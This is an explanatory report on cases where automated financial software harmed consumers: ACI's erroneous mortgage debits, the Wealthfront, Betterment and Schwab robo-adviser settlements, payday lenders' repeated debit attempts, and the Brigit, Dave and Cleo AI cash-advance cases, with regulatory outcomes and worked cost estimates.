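The order requires ACI to detect unauthorized, duplicate or erroneous entries and confirm that entries are authentic before it sends them into the ACH network. ACI must also have proof of the customer's authorization before it starts a payment. The order leaves the method to ACI and sets no limits on volumes or amounts. The attorneys general added a second check, which requires ACI to compare the files it sent with its bank's records every day the network operates. This check can catch mistakes the first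 one missed, but only after ACI has sent the files.

The two settlements also set different conditions for using real data in tests. The attorneys general allow it if a designated official decides, in writing, that artificial data would not give reliable results. The CFPB requires a compelling business reason and the consent of every customer whose data ACI would use, which effectively bans real data from a test involving nearly half a million borrowers.

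ACI paid the CFPB a $25 million penalty, about 18 percent of its 2022 net income. The states imposed another $20 million in October 2023, according to *State Regulators Settle with ACI Payments, Inc. for Unauthorized Transactions*, an announcement by CSBS, the national organization of state bank regulators. State regulators and attorneys general split that amount equally. The two penalties came to about $94 for each affected account, but the money went to government bodies and the CFPB's victims relief fund, and the CFPB's order required no redress.

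Borrowers had to seek compensation elsewhere. Mr. Cooper promised to reimburse their fees, and a class action against ACI, Mr. Cooper and others ended in a settlement valued at $10.55 million. That total overstates the new money available to borrowers. Top Class Actions (2023) reported that it included $2.86 million in overpayments that about 1,200 people had already received and an estimated $1 million for the value of ACI's promise to improve its practices.

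The main fund held $5 million to pay $100 to each person who filed a valid claim. That was enough for at most 50,000 people, about a tenth of those affected, and fewer after lawyers' fees and administrative costs. Another $1 million covered documented losses. Borrowers had to submit a claim form by November 13, 2023, more than two and a half years after the incident. ACI and Mr. Cooper knew whose accounts were in the files, so they could have sent the basic payment without requiring a form, although $5 million split among everyone affected would have been about $10 each.

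ACI Worldwide said that it settled with the CFPB to avoid the cost and distraction of a lawsuit. It described Speedpay as a recent acquisition and said that the error happened shortly after it took over the platform's "legacy data environment". An internal review had found that staff did not follow ACI's policies. The company also said that customers' money had remained safe, and that it expected unnamed third parties to cover most of the cost of both the CFPB case and the class action.

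The defense is partly convincing. ACI took over responsibility for Speedpay's technology on March 1, 2021, less than eight weeks before the test. The platform still ran on the systems of its previous owner, Western Union, and state regulators blamed contractors inherited from that period for bypassing the data controls. But ACI had bought Speedpay in May 2019 and had nearly two years to prepare for the handover. It also ran a large performance test before separating the test system from the live one. It blocked communication between the two sets of servers soon after the incident, so the most important repair does not seem to have been difficult.

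The CFPB found that some people could not make purchases or other payments while their accounts were depleted, so the claim that customers' money was always safe is close to true only if "safe" means that the money was not permanently lost. ACI Worldwide said in its annual report for 2025 that it had complied with the settlements and remained subject to them. The CFPB's order runs until at least June 2028.

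## Robo-advisers: Wealthfront, Betterment and Schwab

Unlike many of ACI's borrowers, clients of a robo-adviser often cannot tell that something is wrong by checking their accounts, because the loss may be a trade that the software never made or a return that the account never earned. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates investment advisers, settled three cases about such losses, with Wealthfront in 2018, Charles Schwab in 2022 and Betterment in 2023.

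The cases involve two different failures. Wealthfront's and Betterment's software monitored clients' accounts less thoroughly than the companies had promised. Schwab's software worked as Schwab intended, holding part of each client's money in cash at Schwab's own bank, although the company's data showed that this would usually cost clients money.

None of the three companies admitted or denied the findings. In the Wealthfront and Betterment cases, the SEC relied mainly on a section of the Investment Advisers Act of 1940 banning practices that operate as a fraud or deceit on clients. An adviser can violate that section through simple negligence.

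### Tax-loss harvesting and the wash-sale rule

An investor who sells an asset for less than it cost has a capital loss, which can reduce the tax on gains from other sales. US taxpayers can also deduct up to $3,000 of losses a year from ordinary income such as wages, and carry any remainder into later years. Tax-loss harvesting means selling investments to obtain these losses while keeping the money in the market.

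Robo-advisers do this mainly with exchange-traded funds (ETFs), which hold a basket of investments and trade like a single share. According to Wealthfront's white paper for clients (2025), the company's software checks every holding in each eligible account daily and estimates the tax benefit of selling by multiplying the possible loss by a tax rate. It weighs that benefit against the cost of trading and the chance of a bigger loss to harvest later. If the benefit is larger, the software sells the fund and buys one that tracks a different but similar index.

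Suppose a client bought Fund A for $10,000 and it is now worth $8,000. The software sells it at a $2,000 loss and puts the $8,000 into Fund B. The client also has a $2,000 long-term gain from selling another investment. According to TaxSlayer's *Capital Gains Tax*, single people with taxable incomes between about $48,000 and $533,000 owed 15 percent on such gains in 2025, so offsetting the gain with the loss saves a client in that group $300. A client with a lower income would have owed nothing on the gain, so the loss would save them nothing.

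Most of the saving comes from delaying tax. Fund B has a cost for tax purposes, or basis, of $8,000. If the client sells it years later for $10,000, they report a $2,000 gain and owe $300, whereas selling Fund A at that price would have produced no gain. The client has in effect had an interest-free loan of $300. Invested at 6 percent for ten years, it would grow to about $537 and leave $237 after the tax bill, ignoring tax on the growth. The client gains more if the loss offsets income taxed at a high rate and the later gain is taxed at a low one. Wealthfront itself says the strategy has very little value over less than two years.

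The wash-sale rule limits tax-loss harvesting. An investor who sells at a loss and buys the same or a "substantially identical" security within 30 days before or after the sale cannot use the loss yet. KPMG explains, in a primer that traces the rule to 1921, that without it investors could record a tax benefit while their economic position stayed the same.

Suppose two weeks after the harvest, the client changes a setting and the software swaps Fund B back for Fund A, with both prices unchanged. The repurchase makes the original sale a wash sale. The client loses the $2,000 deduction for now, but adds $2,000 to the basis of the new Fund A shares. The table compares the two outcomes, assuming a 15 percent tax rate and a later sale for $11,000.

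| | Client keeps Fund B | Software buys Fund A back within 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Loss the client can use this year | $2,000 | $0 |
| Tax saved this year | $300 | $0 |
| Basis of the $8,000 holding | $8,000 | $10,000 |
| Taxable gain on the later sale | $3,000 | $1,000 |
| Tax on the later sale | $450 | $150 |

The client pays a net $150 either way, but with the wash sale, the client loses the use of $300 in the meantime. The IRS's *Case Study 1* makes the same adjustment, adding a disallowed $250 loss to the $800 price of the new shares for a basis of $1,050.

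A wash sale can also be partial. If the software bought back only $400 of Fund A, a twentieth of what it had sold, the client would have to defer only $100 of the $2,000 loss. But a client who buys the replacement in an individual retirement account (IRA) can lose the tax benefit permanently. The IRS disallows the loss but does not raise the basis in the IRA, according to ThinkAdvisor's *What effect does a wash sale have on the replacement stock* (2024).

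The wash-sale rule applies across all of an investor's accounts and, for couples who file jointly, the spouse's accounts too. A program that looks at one account at a time can therefore cause a wash sale through two trades that each seem harmless. To avoid this, it has to check every trade, whatever its purpose, in every account it can see.

### Wealthfront: a promise to monitor every account

From October 2012, when Wealthfront launched its tax-loss harvesting service, it told clients in a white paper that it "monitors all the accounts it manages for each client" to avoid any trade that might trigger a wash sale. The statement was false until mid-May 2016, according to the SEC's *In the Matter of Wealthfront Advisers, LLC* (2018), because Wealthfront had not programmed its software to do this monitoring.

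Wash sales could occur when the software rebalanced a portfolio, trading to restore the intended mix of investments, or when it carried out a client's instruction. A company spokeswoman quoted in Financial Planning's *SEC takes first aim at robos* gave the examples of changing a risk score or making a withdrawal. The part of the system that harvested losses may have worked well by itself while other parts undid some of its trades.

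Wealthfront had no written procedures for confirming that its white paper matched what the software did. In June 2014, an outsider, the blogger and researcher Michael Kitces, disputed the calculations in a Wealthfront paper and argued that it drastically overstated the benefit of tax-loss harvesting to an average investor (InvestmentNews, *Kitces, Wealthfront trade punches over online tax-loss-harvesting feature*, 2014). But claims about monitoring are much harder for outsiders to check than published calculations, because checking them requires access to the software or to many clients' trading records.

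The SEC found that at least 31 percent of the accounts enrolled in harvesting had some wash sales during the period when the statement was false. Wealthfront emphasized another figure from the order, that wash sales made up about 2.3 percent of the losses it harvested for clients from 2014 to 2016. Its spokeswoman told Financial Planning that this reduced the average client's annual harvesting yield from 5.8 percent to 5.67 percent. Harvesting yield is the year's harvested losses divided by the portfolio's value, so it measures tax losses, not investment returns.

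The 31 percent and 2.3 percent figures can both be right because the first is a share of accounts and the second is a share of dollars. A single wash sale of any size puts an account in the 31 percent, and as with Digit's overdrafts, a small risk adds up over time. An account with a 1 percent chance of a wash sale each month has about a 30 percent chance of at least one in three years. If each wash sale involves only a few shares, perhaps because the software invested a small deposit in a fund it had just sold, the disallowed losses remain a small part of the total.

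The two yields add no new evidence, since reducing 5.8 percent by 2.3 percent of itself gives 5.67 percent. On a $100,000 portfolio, the difference is $130 of harvested losses a year, which would save about $20 in tax at a 15 percent rate. But this average includes accounts without wash sales. If all the wash sales fell on 31 percent of accounts, and those accounts were typical in size, their owners lost the immediate use of about 7.4 percent of their harvested losses. On $100,000, that is $430 of losses, which would save $64 in tax at a 15 percent rate or $172 at the 40 percent rate that Wealthfront uses in one of its examples.

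This estimate is rough because the two percentages cover different periods. The company's figure includes more than seven months after mid-May 2016, when wash sales may have been less common. A yield of 5.8 percent is also higher than the 3.87 percent a year that Wealthfront later reported for its Classic portfolios over a decade, and a lower yield would mean smaller losses. Most clients would also eventually recover the tax saving through the higher basis.

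So the company was probably right that the wash sales cost most clients little. The false statement still mattered, because clients who believed it had no reason to wait a month before changing their risk scores.

Wealthfront paid a $250,000 penalty to the US Treasury. The order required the company to send every client a copy but not to compensate them. Only part of the penalty relates to wash sales, because the SEC also objected to Wealthfront's retweets of praise from clients, employees and investors, and to about $97,000 in payments to bloggers who referred new clients. The SEC (2018) said this case and a smaller one, announced the same day, were its first enforcement actions against robo-advisers.

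Wealthfront's July 2025 white paper contains the same sentence about monitoring all accounts. The SEC found the sentence false only for the period up to May 2016. Elsewhere in the paper, the company says only that it manages the timing of its trades "to help avoid wash sales".

### Betterment: scans that ran half as often, or never

At Wealthfront, other trades undid some of the tax-loss harvesting. Betterment's clients lost money because its software harvested too few losses. Betterment introduced the service in 2014 as an option, and by January 2023 clients had turned it on for more than 275,000 accounts.

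The SEC's *In the Matter of Betterment LLC* (2023) describes several failures that together cost clients about $4 million in potential tax benefits. The last column below shows the SEC's loss estimate divided by the number of accounts.

| Failure | When it occurred | Accounts that lost benefits | Estimated loss | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scans every second trading day, not daily | January 2016 to April 2019 | About 25,000 | $1.9 million | $76 |
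| Undisclosed limits for clients with more than one type of portfolio | September 2017 to January 2019 | At least 3,200 | $1 million | About $310 |
| Two coding errors that turned harvesting off | November 2015 to January 2019 | At least 700 | $1.1 million | About $1,570 |

#### Less frequent scans

Betterment originally scanned each account every day US markets were open. In January 2016, it divided clients into two groups and scanned them on alternate days because of limits on how much trading it could handle. It did not tell clients about the change or analyze how it might affect them.

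A fund's price can recover before the next scan for losses. If a client bought a fund for $10,000 and it fell to $9,000 on Tuesday but rose to $9,600 on Wednesday, a Tuesday scan could harvest a $1,000 loss and a Wednesday scan only $400. Over several years, these missed losses cost each affected client a fairly small amount on average.

Betterment kept advertising daily scans after an engineering decision had made that previously accurate description false. Whenever the software harvested a loss, the company emailed the client that the service worked "every day", and it based the hypothetical results in its white paper on daily scanning.

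Betterment tried to address this kind of problem in July 2017 by requiring its compliance chief to consider whether software changes called for new disclosures. But the incorrect statements remained until spring 2019, when the company also returned to daily scans. The SEC found that until April 2021, Betterment lacked adequate procedures to make sure its engineers and compliance staff talked to each other.

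#### Limits on mixed portfolios

From September 2017, clients could combine a portfolio designed by Betterment with one designed by an outside manager. The same fund could appear in both, so selling it in one and buying it in the other might cause a wash sale. Betterment prevented this by blocking harvesting in some types of investment where the two portfolios overlapped.

The precaution was sensible, and closer to what Wealthfront had claimed to do. But Betterment did not explain that choosing a second type of portfolio could reduce harvesting, and it suggested in one disclosure that the service would not change. Clients who cared about the tax savings might have chosen differently if they had known. When Betterment told them in January 2019, it did not try to identify who had lost money.

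#### Accounts that the software never scanned

The coding errors affected the fewest people but cost each of them the most. Both disabled tax-loss harvesting for clients who had switched it on. One stopped two client databases from working together properly and affected at least 150 accounts from April 2016 to January 2019. The other affected more than 600 joint trust accounts from November 2015 to June 2018.

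Betterment learned of the first error from an outside investment adviser's question and of the second from a client's. Clients had little to alert them, because a missed harvest produces no fee or strange entry on a statement. An account can also go for long periods without a harvest because markets are rising.

Betterment could have compared the accounts enrolled in tax-loss harvesting with the accounts its software scanned each day. This would have revealed any enrolled account that went unscanned for a week. But Betterment may not have had the records to do this. When the SEC asked which clients had enabled harvesting between March 2016 and October 2017, the company could not answer accurately.

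Betterment also responded incompletely to the two inquiries. After the client's question in June 2018, it fixed the trust-account error but didn't tell the other affected clients, because it wrongly concluded that they had lost nothing. After the adviser's question in January 2019, it determined that the database error had lasted nearly three years, but told clients by email that they might have missed harvests "in 2018". It gave some of them credits totaling about $28,600 for that year, but no credits for earlier years.

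Betterment also credited the same adviser's clients with about $9,000 after the adviser asked how much harvesting their accounts had received. At the time, it paid nothing to other clients affected by the limits on mixed portfolios. As with Digit's overdraft refunds, whether clients got money back depended partly on whether someone had complained.

In July 2018, a month after the client's question, Betterment added a disclaimer to its contract saying that it made "no guarantees regarding the frequency and/or timing" of harvests and accepted no liability for missed ones. The SEC did not say that the question prompted the disclaimer. Betterment did not notify existing clients, since the contract let it change the terms without notice and left clients to check its website for changes. The SEC found that Betterment breached its duty to clients by changing the contract without notice. In March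 2023, Betterment began promising advance notice of important changes.

#### The $9 million settlement

Betterment agreed to pay $9 million into a fund for affected clients. The payment is legally a penalty, but the money goes first to compensating clients, with interest if there is enough. Anything left over goes to the US Treasury. The fund is more than twice the SEC's estimate of clients' losses, so it should cover them in full, apart from amounts too small to send.

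In its response, Betterment (2023) said that the problems involved less than 1 percent of all the losses it had harvested since the service began, and that it expected the median payout to be under $100. Both figures are plausible, because most affected clients lost money only through the less frequent scans. But the median shows almost nothing about the roughly 700 accounts where harvesting was off, some for more than two years. The total used for the 1 percent figure also includes almost four years of harvesting after the problems ended, which lowers the percentage.

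### Schwab: a cash share that paid the company

Wealthfront and Betterment had no obvious reason to want the wash sales or coding errors, but Schwab profited directly from the compulsory cash holdings that cost its clients money. Its robo-adviser, Schwab Intelligent Portfolios, opened in 2015 and charged no advisory fee. The software divided each client's money between ETFs and cash, then traded automatically to maintain those proportions.

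Schwab moved the cash to its affiliated bank, which lent it out and kept the difference between the interest on the loans and the interest it paid clients. Cash was a major source of revenue for the company, which also received payments from fund managers and from the firms that carried out its trades, according to InvestmentNews' *Schwab 'robo-adviser' bets big on cash and 'smart' beta*. Hello Digit had similarly kept interest on its customers' savings. Banks now worry that AI agents will move customers' deposits to accounts that pay more.

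From March 2015 to November 2018, Schwab told clients in its disclosures that a "disciplined portfolio construction methodology" determined the amount of cash in their portfolios, and that the service sought "optimal" returns. According to the SEC's *Schwab Subsidiaries Misled Robo-Adviser Clients about Absence of Hidden Fees* (2022), Schwab's own data showed that under most market conditions, the cash would lower clients' returns without reducing their risk. The agency's enforcement director, Gurbir Grewal, said the amount of cash was "decided by how much money the company wanted to make".

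Schwab disclosed the cash holdings. Shidler (2015), in *Schwab tells the SEC its robo-advisor has a 30 basis-point fee*, reported in February 2015 that a company filing showed as much as 30 percent of clients' assets going to Schwab Bank. The SEC objected that Schwab misrepresented how it had chosen the amount and did not disclose the likely cost to clients.

Schwab defended the cash in its automated portfolios in a 2015 commentary for InvestmentNews, *Charles Schwab makes its case for using cash in its automated portfolios*. It argued that cautious investors need defensive assets and that cash was less volatile than short-term bonds or gold. It attributed complaints about the drag on returns to "omissions and faulty comparisons". These are reasonable arguments for holding some cash, but not for making the amount depend on the company's revenue.

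Schwab's other defense is that the cash paid for the service. In its *Schwab Statement on Settlement With SEC Related to 2015-2018 Disclosures* (2022), the company said it was proud to let investors avoid an advisory fee in return for holding part of their money in cash. That can be a fair exchange if clients know the price. But Schwab had advertised the service as having no hidden fees, which made it hard for clients to see that the cash holding was one.

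#### What "no advisory fee" could cost

Suppose a client has $50,000 in the service, with 12 percent, or $6,000, in cash. If the cash earns 1 percent and the investments it displaced would have earned 6 percent, the client gives up $300 a year, or 0.6 percent of the portfolio. Wealthfront's openly stated fee of 0.25 percent would come to $125 a year on the same portfolio.

The client would not see a $300 charge. If everything outside the cash also earns 6 percent, the account gains $2,700 in the first year rather than $3,000, and a client who sees a gain is unlikely to suspect a cost. After ten years at the same rates, the account would hold about $84,600 instead of $89,500.

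The result depends on the market. If the displaced investments fell 10 percent in a year while the cash earned 1 percent, the client would be $660 better off with the cash. This is why the SEC's finding refers to most market conditions, not all.

The client's loss can also be much larger than Schwab's gain. If the bank lent the $6,000 at 3 percent and paid the client 1 percent, it would earn $120 a year before expenses. In this example, a stated annual fee of $120 would have given Schwab the same income and left the client $180 a year better off, but Schwab could not have advertised the service as free of advisory fees.

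Testing would probably not have exposed the problem at Schwab. Betterment could have found its unscanned accounts by comparing what the software did with what the company had promised clients. The same check at Schwab would have shown the software holding 12 percent in cash, as its settings required. A reviewer would have had to ask who chose that number, what alternatives they had considered and how much the company earned from each. The answers were in Schwab's internal analyses, which clients could not see.

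#### Repayment, and the product since

Schwab paid $186.5 million, which the SEC rounds to $187 million. About $52 million was disgorgement (profits a company must give up) plus interest, and about $135 million was a civil penalty. The whole amount went into a fund for affected clients. Schwab also had to hire an independent consultant to review its disclosures and advertising.

On June 7, 2022, six days before the SEC announced its settlement, a federal judge in California dismissed a class action that clients had brought over the same product, according to ThinkAdvisor's *SEC Slams Schwab for $186M Over Misleading 'No Hidden Fee' Ads* (2022).

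According to ThinkAdvisor's *Schwab Sends Settlement Checks to Robo-Advisor Clients* (2023), checks went out on December 30, 2022 to everyone due at least $5 per account. One couple received $1,873. Unlike Digit's customers and the borrowers in the ACI case, Schwab's clients did not have to request the money, but they had to cash the check by March 30, 2023 or forfeit it.

The settlement changed what Schwab told clients more than how it invested their money. A spokesperson said in January 2023 that cash still averaged 10 percent of the portfolios. David Goldstone, an analyst who follows robo-advisers, told ThinkAdvisor that Schwab now clearly disclosed the high cash share and the revenue it produced, but that the cash would still drag on returns.

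Clients must still hold the cash, and Schwab Bank still earns income on it, according to Charles Schwab's *Schwab Intelligent Portfolios® Sweep Program*. Clients now get a rate tied to the yield on one of Schwab's money market funds, which was 3.21 percent in June 2026. The bank can change the method with 30 days' notice to Schwab. At that rate, the client in the example would give up about $167 a year instead of $300, which is still more than a 0.25 percent fee would cost.

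## Cash-advance apps and payday lenders: repeated withdrawals

A payday loan is a small, expensive loan that usually falls due on the borrower's next payday. Cash-advance apps offer something similar, but often charge membership fees or "tips" instead of interest. Both take repayment by debiting the customer's bank account, with permission the customer gave when signing up. Unlike Digit's software, which was meant to withdraw only what customers could spare, a lender's software withdraws what they owe. Because these customers were short of money when they borrowed, their accounts will sometimes be nearly empty when the lender debits them.

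Regulators have objected to some lenders' practice of debiting accounts again after earlier attempts had failed, which could cost the borrower a bank fee each time. Regulators have also accused some cash-advance apps of charging a monthly fee that customers struggled to cancel, or could not cancel at all until they had repaid an advance.

### How the software collects

Online payday lenders often send the loan to the borrower's checking account over the ACH network and collect repayment the same way. Their software usually times the debit for the day the borrower's wages or benefits arrive. If the account holds too little, the bank can pay the debit anyway and charge an overdraft fee, or reject it and charge a non-sufficient funds (NSF) fee. The lender may add a late fee, a returned-payment fee or both.

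After a bank rejects a debit, the software can send it again a few days later or on the next payday. It can also split the payment into smaller debits, in case the account can cover at least one. The CFPB (2016) gives the example of a lender that sends three $100 requests on the day a borrower owes $300.

The table shows how splitting affects that borrower if the bank rejects any debit the balance cannot cover and charges $34 each time, the typical fee in 2012.

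| Balance on payday | One $300 debit | Three $100 debits |
|---|---|---|
| $60 | Lender collects nothing; borrower pays $34 in fees | Lender collects nothing; borrower pays $102 in fees |
| $150 | Lender collects nothing; borrower pays $34 in fees | Lender collects $100; borrower pays $68 in fees |
| $350 | Lender collects $300; no fees | Lender collects $300; no fees |

The borrower with $60 ends the day $42 overdrawn and still owes $300. A single debit would have left $26 in the account. If the software repeats the three debits the following Tuesday and the account is still empty, the bank fees reach $204 and the borrower still owes the full $300. If the software decides on the retry only a day ahead, the borrower has too little time to order the bank to stop it.

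Some banks now charge less for rejected debits. Bank of America, for example, abolished its NSF fee in 2022 and cut its overdraft fee from $35 to $10. These changes do not affect the fees that lenders charge for a failed payment.

### What the CFPB found about retries

The most detailed evidence on retries dates from 2011 and 2012. The CFPB's *Online Payday Loan Payments* (2016) used 18 months of checking-account records from several large banks. It identified 332 companies in the records that made high-cost loans online or by phone, and examined 19,685 accounts that at least one of them had tried to debit.

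Half of these accounts had no overdraft or rejected payment involving the lenders. The other half incurred an average of $185 in bank fees, and a tenth of that half incurred at least $432. Almost half of the $185 came from repeated attempts on later days ($50) and extra debits on the same day ($39). The rest, about $97, came from debits that did not follow a failure.

The records did not distinguish retries from scheduled payments, but the timing suggests that many debits after a failure were retries. After a first failure, 60 percent of the next debits came within a week, compared with 3 percent after a success.

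Once a debit had failed, further attempts usually failed too. The failure rate was 6 percent for debits with no earlier failure, 70 percent for second attempts, and 73, 83 and 85 percent for the third, fourth and fifth. About a third of the successful second attempts went through only because the bank let the account go overdrawn. Even when the second attempt came two weeks later, probably on the next payday, 67 percent failed, perhaps because some borrowers had stopped having their wages paid into the account.

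Splitting a payment into several debits does not seem to have worked well either. About a third of all debits came on the same day as another from the same lender, and one lender sent 11 to a single account in a day. Splitting can help the lender only when some of the day's debits succeed and others fail, and just 3 percent of same-day debits fell on such days. Another 76 percent fell on days when all of them succeeded, and 21 percent on days when all of them failed. Some of these debits may not have been split payments, because a borrower could have had two loans or owed a fee as well as an installment.

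#### Objections to the study

Consumer Finance Monitor's *The CFPB's report on online payday loan payments* (2016) argued that the agency had exaggerated the problem. It pointed out that 94 percent of first debits succeeded, and that online lenders had since largely moved from single-payment loans to installment loans, whose smaller payments were less likely to fail. These are good reasons not to treat $185 as a current figure.

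The criticism of the sample is weaker. The study covered only people who qualified for short-term advances from their own banks. Consumer Finance Monitor argued that these borrowers probably had worse credit than other payday borrowers, because otherwise they would have taken the cheaper bank advance. But to qualify, they also had to receive regular electronic deposits, which suggests steadier incomes than some other borrowers had.

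Consumer Finance Monitor also calculated that a lender willing to retry three times might collect nearly 58 percent of payments that fail at first, since 1 − (0.70 × 0.73 × 0.83) = 0.576. This assumes that the lender always retries after a failure, and that the debts lenders gave up on were as easy to collect as those they pursued. In the study, lenders tried again after 75 percent of first failures, 66 percent of second failures and 50 percent of third failures. At those rates, up to three retries would collect about 34 percent.

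Failed debits may also lead to people losing their bank accounts, but this is harder to establish. In the CFPB's study, banks closed 36 percent of accounts in which an online lender's debit had failed, compared with 6 percent of those in which every online lender's debit went through without an overdraft. Consumer Finance Monitor objected that the CFPB had not compared customers with similar credit profiles. The study's one closer comparison is with accounts that had a rejected payment of another kind but none from an online lender, and banks closed 9 percent of those. A failed debit from an online lender was therefore a sign of unusual trouble, but it may not have caused the closure, and the CFPB did not say that it had.

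### The two-attempt rule

In 2017 the CFPB adopted a rule that stops lenders from debiting an account again after two consecutive attempts fail for lack of funds, unless the borrower gives new permission. In the example above, the rule would have barred the lender from trying again on Tuesday without asking the borrower. Asking is also likely to be more useful than another attempt, since the borrower usually knows when more money will arrive.

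The National Consumer Law Center, which campaigns for borrowers, says the rule covers payday lenders, some "buy now, pay later" lenders, and installment lenders that charge more than 36 percent a year (NCLC, 2025). Lenders must also notify the borrower before the first withdrawal and, after two withdrawals fail, explain the borrower's rights. The rule exempts some transfers by banks that hold the borrower's account, according to the ABA Banking Journal. Whether it covers a particular cash-advance app depends partly on whether the advances count as loans, which some providers dispute.

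The rule's limits on withdrawals took almost eight years to come into force. American Banker's *CFPB will not enforce payday lending rule* blames the delay mostly on lawsuits by payday trade groups. In 2020 the CFPB repealed the rule's other main part, which required lenders to check whether borrowers could afford to repay. A federal appeals court upheld the withdrawal limits, and they took effect on March 30, 2025. Two days earlier, the CFPB announced that it would not prioritize enforcing them.

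The limits remained in force in July 2026, although the CFPB had said that enforcing them was not a priority. That month, National Law Review's *CFPB's 2026 Regulatory Agenda Tees Up Long-Awaited NPRM to Reconsider Payday Lending* (2026) reported that the agency planned to propose reconsidering the limits, possibly before August. It advised lenders to keep complying, because any change would take time and might face a legal challenge.

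Lenders' supporters think the rule goes too far. The American Banker opinion piece *The CFPB's small-dollar lending rule has clearly backfired on consumers* calls the payment restrictions unprecedented and criticizes the required notices for confusing language and inflexible timing. The limit on attempts also hurts lenders, who may have to give up or turn to debt collectors if a borrower ignores a request for new permission.

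### Brigit, Dave and Cleo AI

The federal cases against three cash-advance apps concern other charges the companies collected from customers' accounts, and the advertising that persuaded people to sign up. The FTC brought cases against Brigit in November 2023 and Cleo AI in March 2025, and announced a settlement with each case. It sued Dave in November 2024. The Department of Justice took over that case in December and added Dave's chief executive, Jason Wilk, as a defendant.

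The table summarizes the allegations, which no court has tested at trial. They come from the FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Judgment, and Other Relief* (2023) against Brigit, the Department of Justice's *Amended Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Judgment, Civil Penalty Judgment* (2024) against Dave, and the FTC's announcement about Cleo.

| | Brigit | Dave | Cleo AI |
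|---|---|---|---|
| Advertised advance | Up to $250 | Up to $500 | Hundreds of dollars |
| What customers could get | About 1% of paying members had access to $250, and about 20% could get nothing | New users got a $500 offer less than once in 45,000 decisions; the most common offer was $25 | Almost no one received close to the advertised amount |
| Extra charge for fast delivery | $0.99, from June 2022 | $3 to $25 | Yes, but the money could still take until the next day |
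| Membership | $9.99 a month | $1 a month | Monthly subscription |

It is easy to argue that an offer of "up to $500" is deceptive when the odds of getting $500 are 1 in 45,000, even though the offer is literally true if one customer gets that amount. Cleo's internal policies allegedly limited advances to less than the company advertised, according to Orrick's *FTC acts against finance app for alleged deceptive cash advance practices* (2025).

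Dave's software made a new decision each time a customer opened the app's home screen or advance page. More than three-quarters of the decisions about new users produced no offer, but a person refused on Monday might get an offer on Friday. On average, more than 40 percent of new users received no offer at all in a calendar month.

#### Fees and tips

A few dollars in fees is a large share of a small advance. A Dave customer who took $25 with the cheapest express delivery ($3) and the preset 15 percent tip ($3.75) would have paid $6.75, or 27 percent of the advance, on top of the $1 monthly membership.

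Many customers allegedly did not know they were tipping. After accepting an advance, they saw a message that the money was on its way and a large green "Thank you!" button. Tapping the button added the tip. To avoid tipping, customers had to choose a custom tip and drag a slider to zero, while food disappeared from around a cartoon child.

Dave's tip screen suggested that tips paid for "healthy meals". Dave donated 10 cents for each percentage point of the tip, according to the Department of Justice. A 15 percent tip on a $100 advance would have sent $1.50 to charity and left Dave with $13.50.

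Dave also tested the screen without the meals, and the share of new users who tipped fell by about a third, while tip revenue fell by almost a quarter. The Department of Justice alleges that Wilk concluded the meals were important to revenue, and that Dave kept showing them to nearly everyone who took an advance.

#### Obstacles to cancelling

Brigit posted no customer-service phone number, and customers who asked to cancel by email or chatbot usually got instructions to use the app. According to the ABA Banking Journal's account of the complaint, the app then led them through several pages, sent them back to Brigit's website and required a reason for leaving.

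Canceling Dave's monthly charge took at least nine steps. From August 2021 to November 2022, customers with a Dave bank account could not cancel it in the app at all. One customer needed 27 days, nine messages and a threat to contact the Better Business Bureau to stop the charge. Cleo's customers reported that monthly charges continued after they had repeatedly asked to cancel.

The worst obstacle was that all three companies allegedly refused to let customers cancel while they still owed an advance. A Brigit member who owed $50 and needed three months to repay it would pay $29.97 in membership fees in the meantime and still owe the full $50. Brigit also allegedly blocked new advances until the member had repaid the old one, so the fees did not give the member access to more cash. The membership fee was in effect a late fee, which Brigit had promised not to charge.

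#### Settlements and replies

Brigit agreed to pay $18 million for refunds but said it "vehemently denies" the allegations, according to Kiplinger's *Users of Fintech App Brigit to Get $18M in Refunds*. The FTC sent Brigit customers more than $17 million in November 2024. Cleo agreed to pay $17 million for refunds. Its settlement requires the company to state subscription terms clearly, get customers' informed consent before charging them, and give them a simple way to cancel.

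Dave is fighting the suit against it, which it called "without any basis" and an example of "government overreach" in a statement quoted by JD Supra. A judge refused to dismiss the case in September 2025, which means the allegations would amount to a valid legal claim if proved. Dave filed its answer the next month. At the end of 2025 it had set aside $7.8 million for all legal claims where it considered a loss probable and could estimate the amount.

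The government was still pursuing the case in November 2026, according to a National Consumer Law Center press release opposing Dave's bid to open a national bank (Rouzer, 2026, *Payday Loan App Dave Files National Bank Application*). Dave now charges $5 or 5 percent of each advance, whichever is higher. This fee is easier to understand than a tip, but still expensive for small advances. A $5 fee on $50 repaid after a week is 10 percent, or an annual rate of 521 percent.

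### Who pays for another attempt

Sending a debit costs a lender very little, so a lender seeking to maximize collections has a reason to program its software to keep trying while there is any real chance of payment. When an attempt fails, the borrower pays the bank a fee. The CFPB's figures allow a rough comparison between the lender's expected collections and the borrower's expected bank fees.

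| Attempt | Fails | Succeeds only by overdrawing the account | Lender's average collection | Borrower's estimated bank fee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6% | 6% | $152 | $4 |
| Second | 70% | 10% | $53 | $24 |
| Third | 73% | 8% | $46 | $24 |
| Fourth | 83% | 7% | $32 | $27 |
| Fifth | 85% | 5% | $21 | $27 |

The last column is the chance of a failure or overdraft times the typical $34 fee, reduced by 13 percent because banks charged no fee on that share of these debits. For the second attempt, that is 0.80 × $34 × 0.87, or about $24.

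By the lender's fifth attempt to debit the account, the borrower could expect to lose more in bank fees than the lender could expect to collect. The lender still had a financial reason to try, because the fees did not reduce its profit. A successful debit at least reduced the borrower's debt, but the bank fees did not.

If lenders had to refund these fees, a fifth attempt would lose them money on average, and a fourth would bring in only about $5 after the refund. A third attempt would still be worthwhile, so the 2017 rule stops the debits earlier than a refund requirement would. But a refund requirement would also give lenders a reason to check that the account had money before every attempt, including the first two, which the rule allows.

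Cash-advance apps are better able than a lender that holds only an account number to check for a recent deposit before sending a debit, because their customers link their bank accounts when they sign up. The check could still be wrong if the balance is out of date. The company could also find and refund bank fees, as Digit could have, and count them as part of the cost of retrying a debit.

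## Bank of America and Apple Card: automated handling of customers' disputes

Bank customers who lose money to a mistake or theft have a legal right to an investigation, unlike Digit's customers, who had to persuade the company to refund a fee. Bank of America replaced many of its investigations with software that automatically refused claims, including a large number of valid ones. Tens of thousands of disputes about the Apple Card, a credit card that Apple ran with the bank Goldman Sachs, never reached the people who were supposed to investigate them. Bank of America, Apple and Goldman Sachs all settled with the CFPB without admitting or denying its findings.

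### Bank of America's fraud filter

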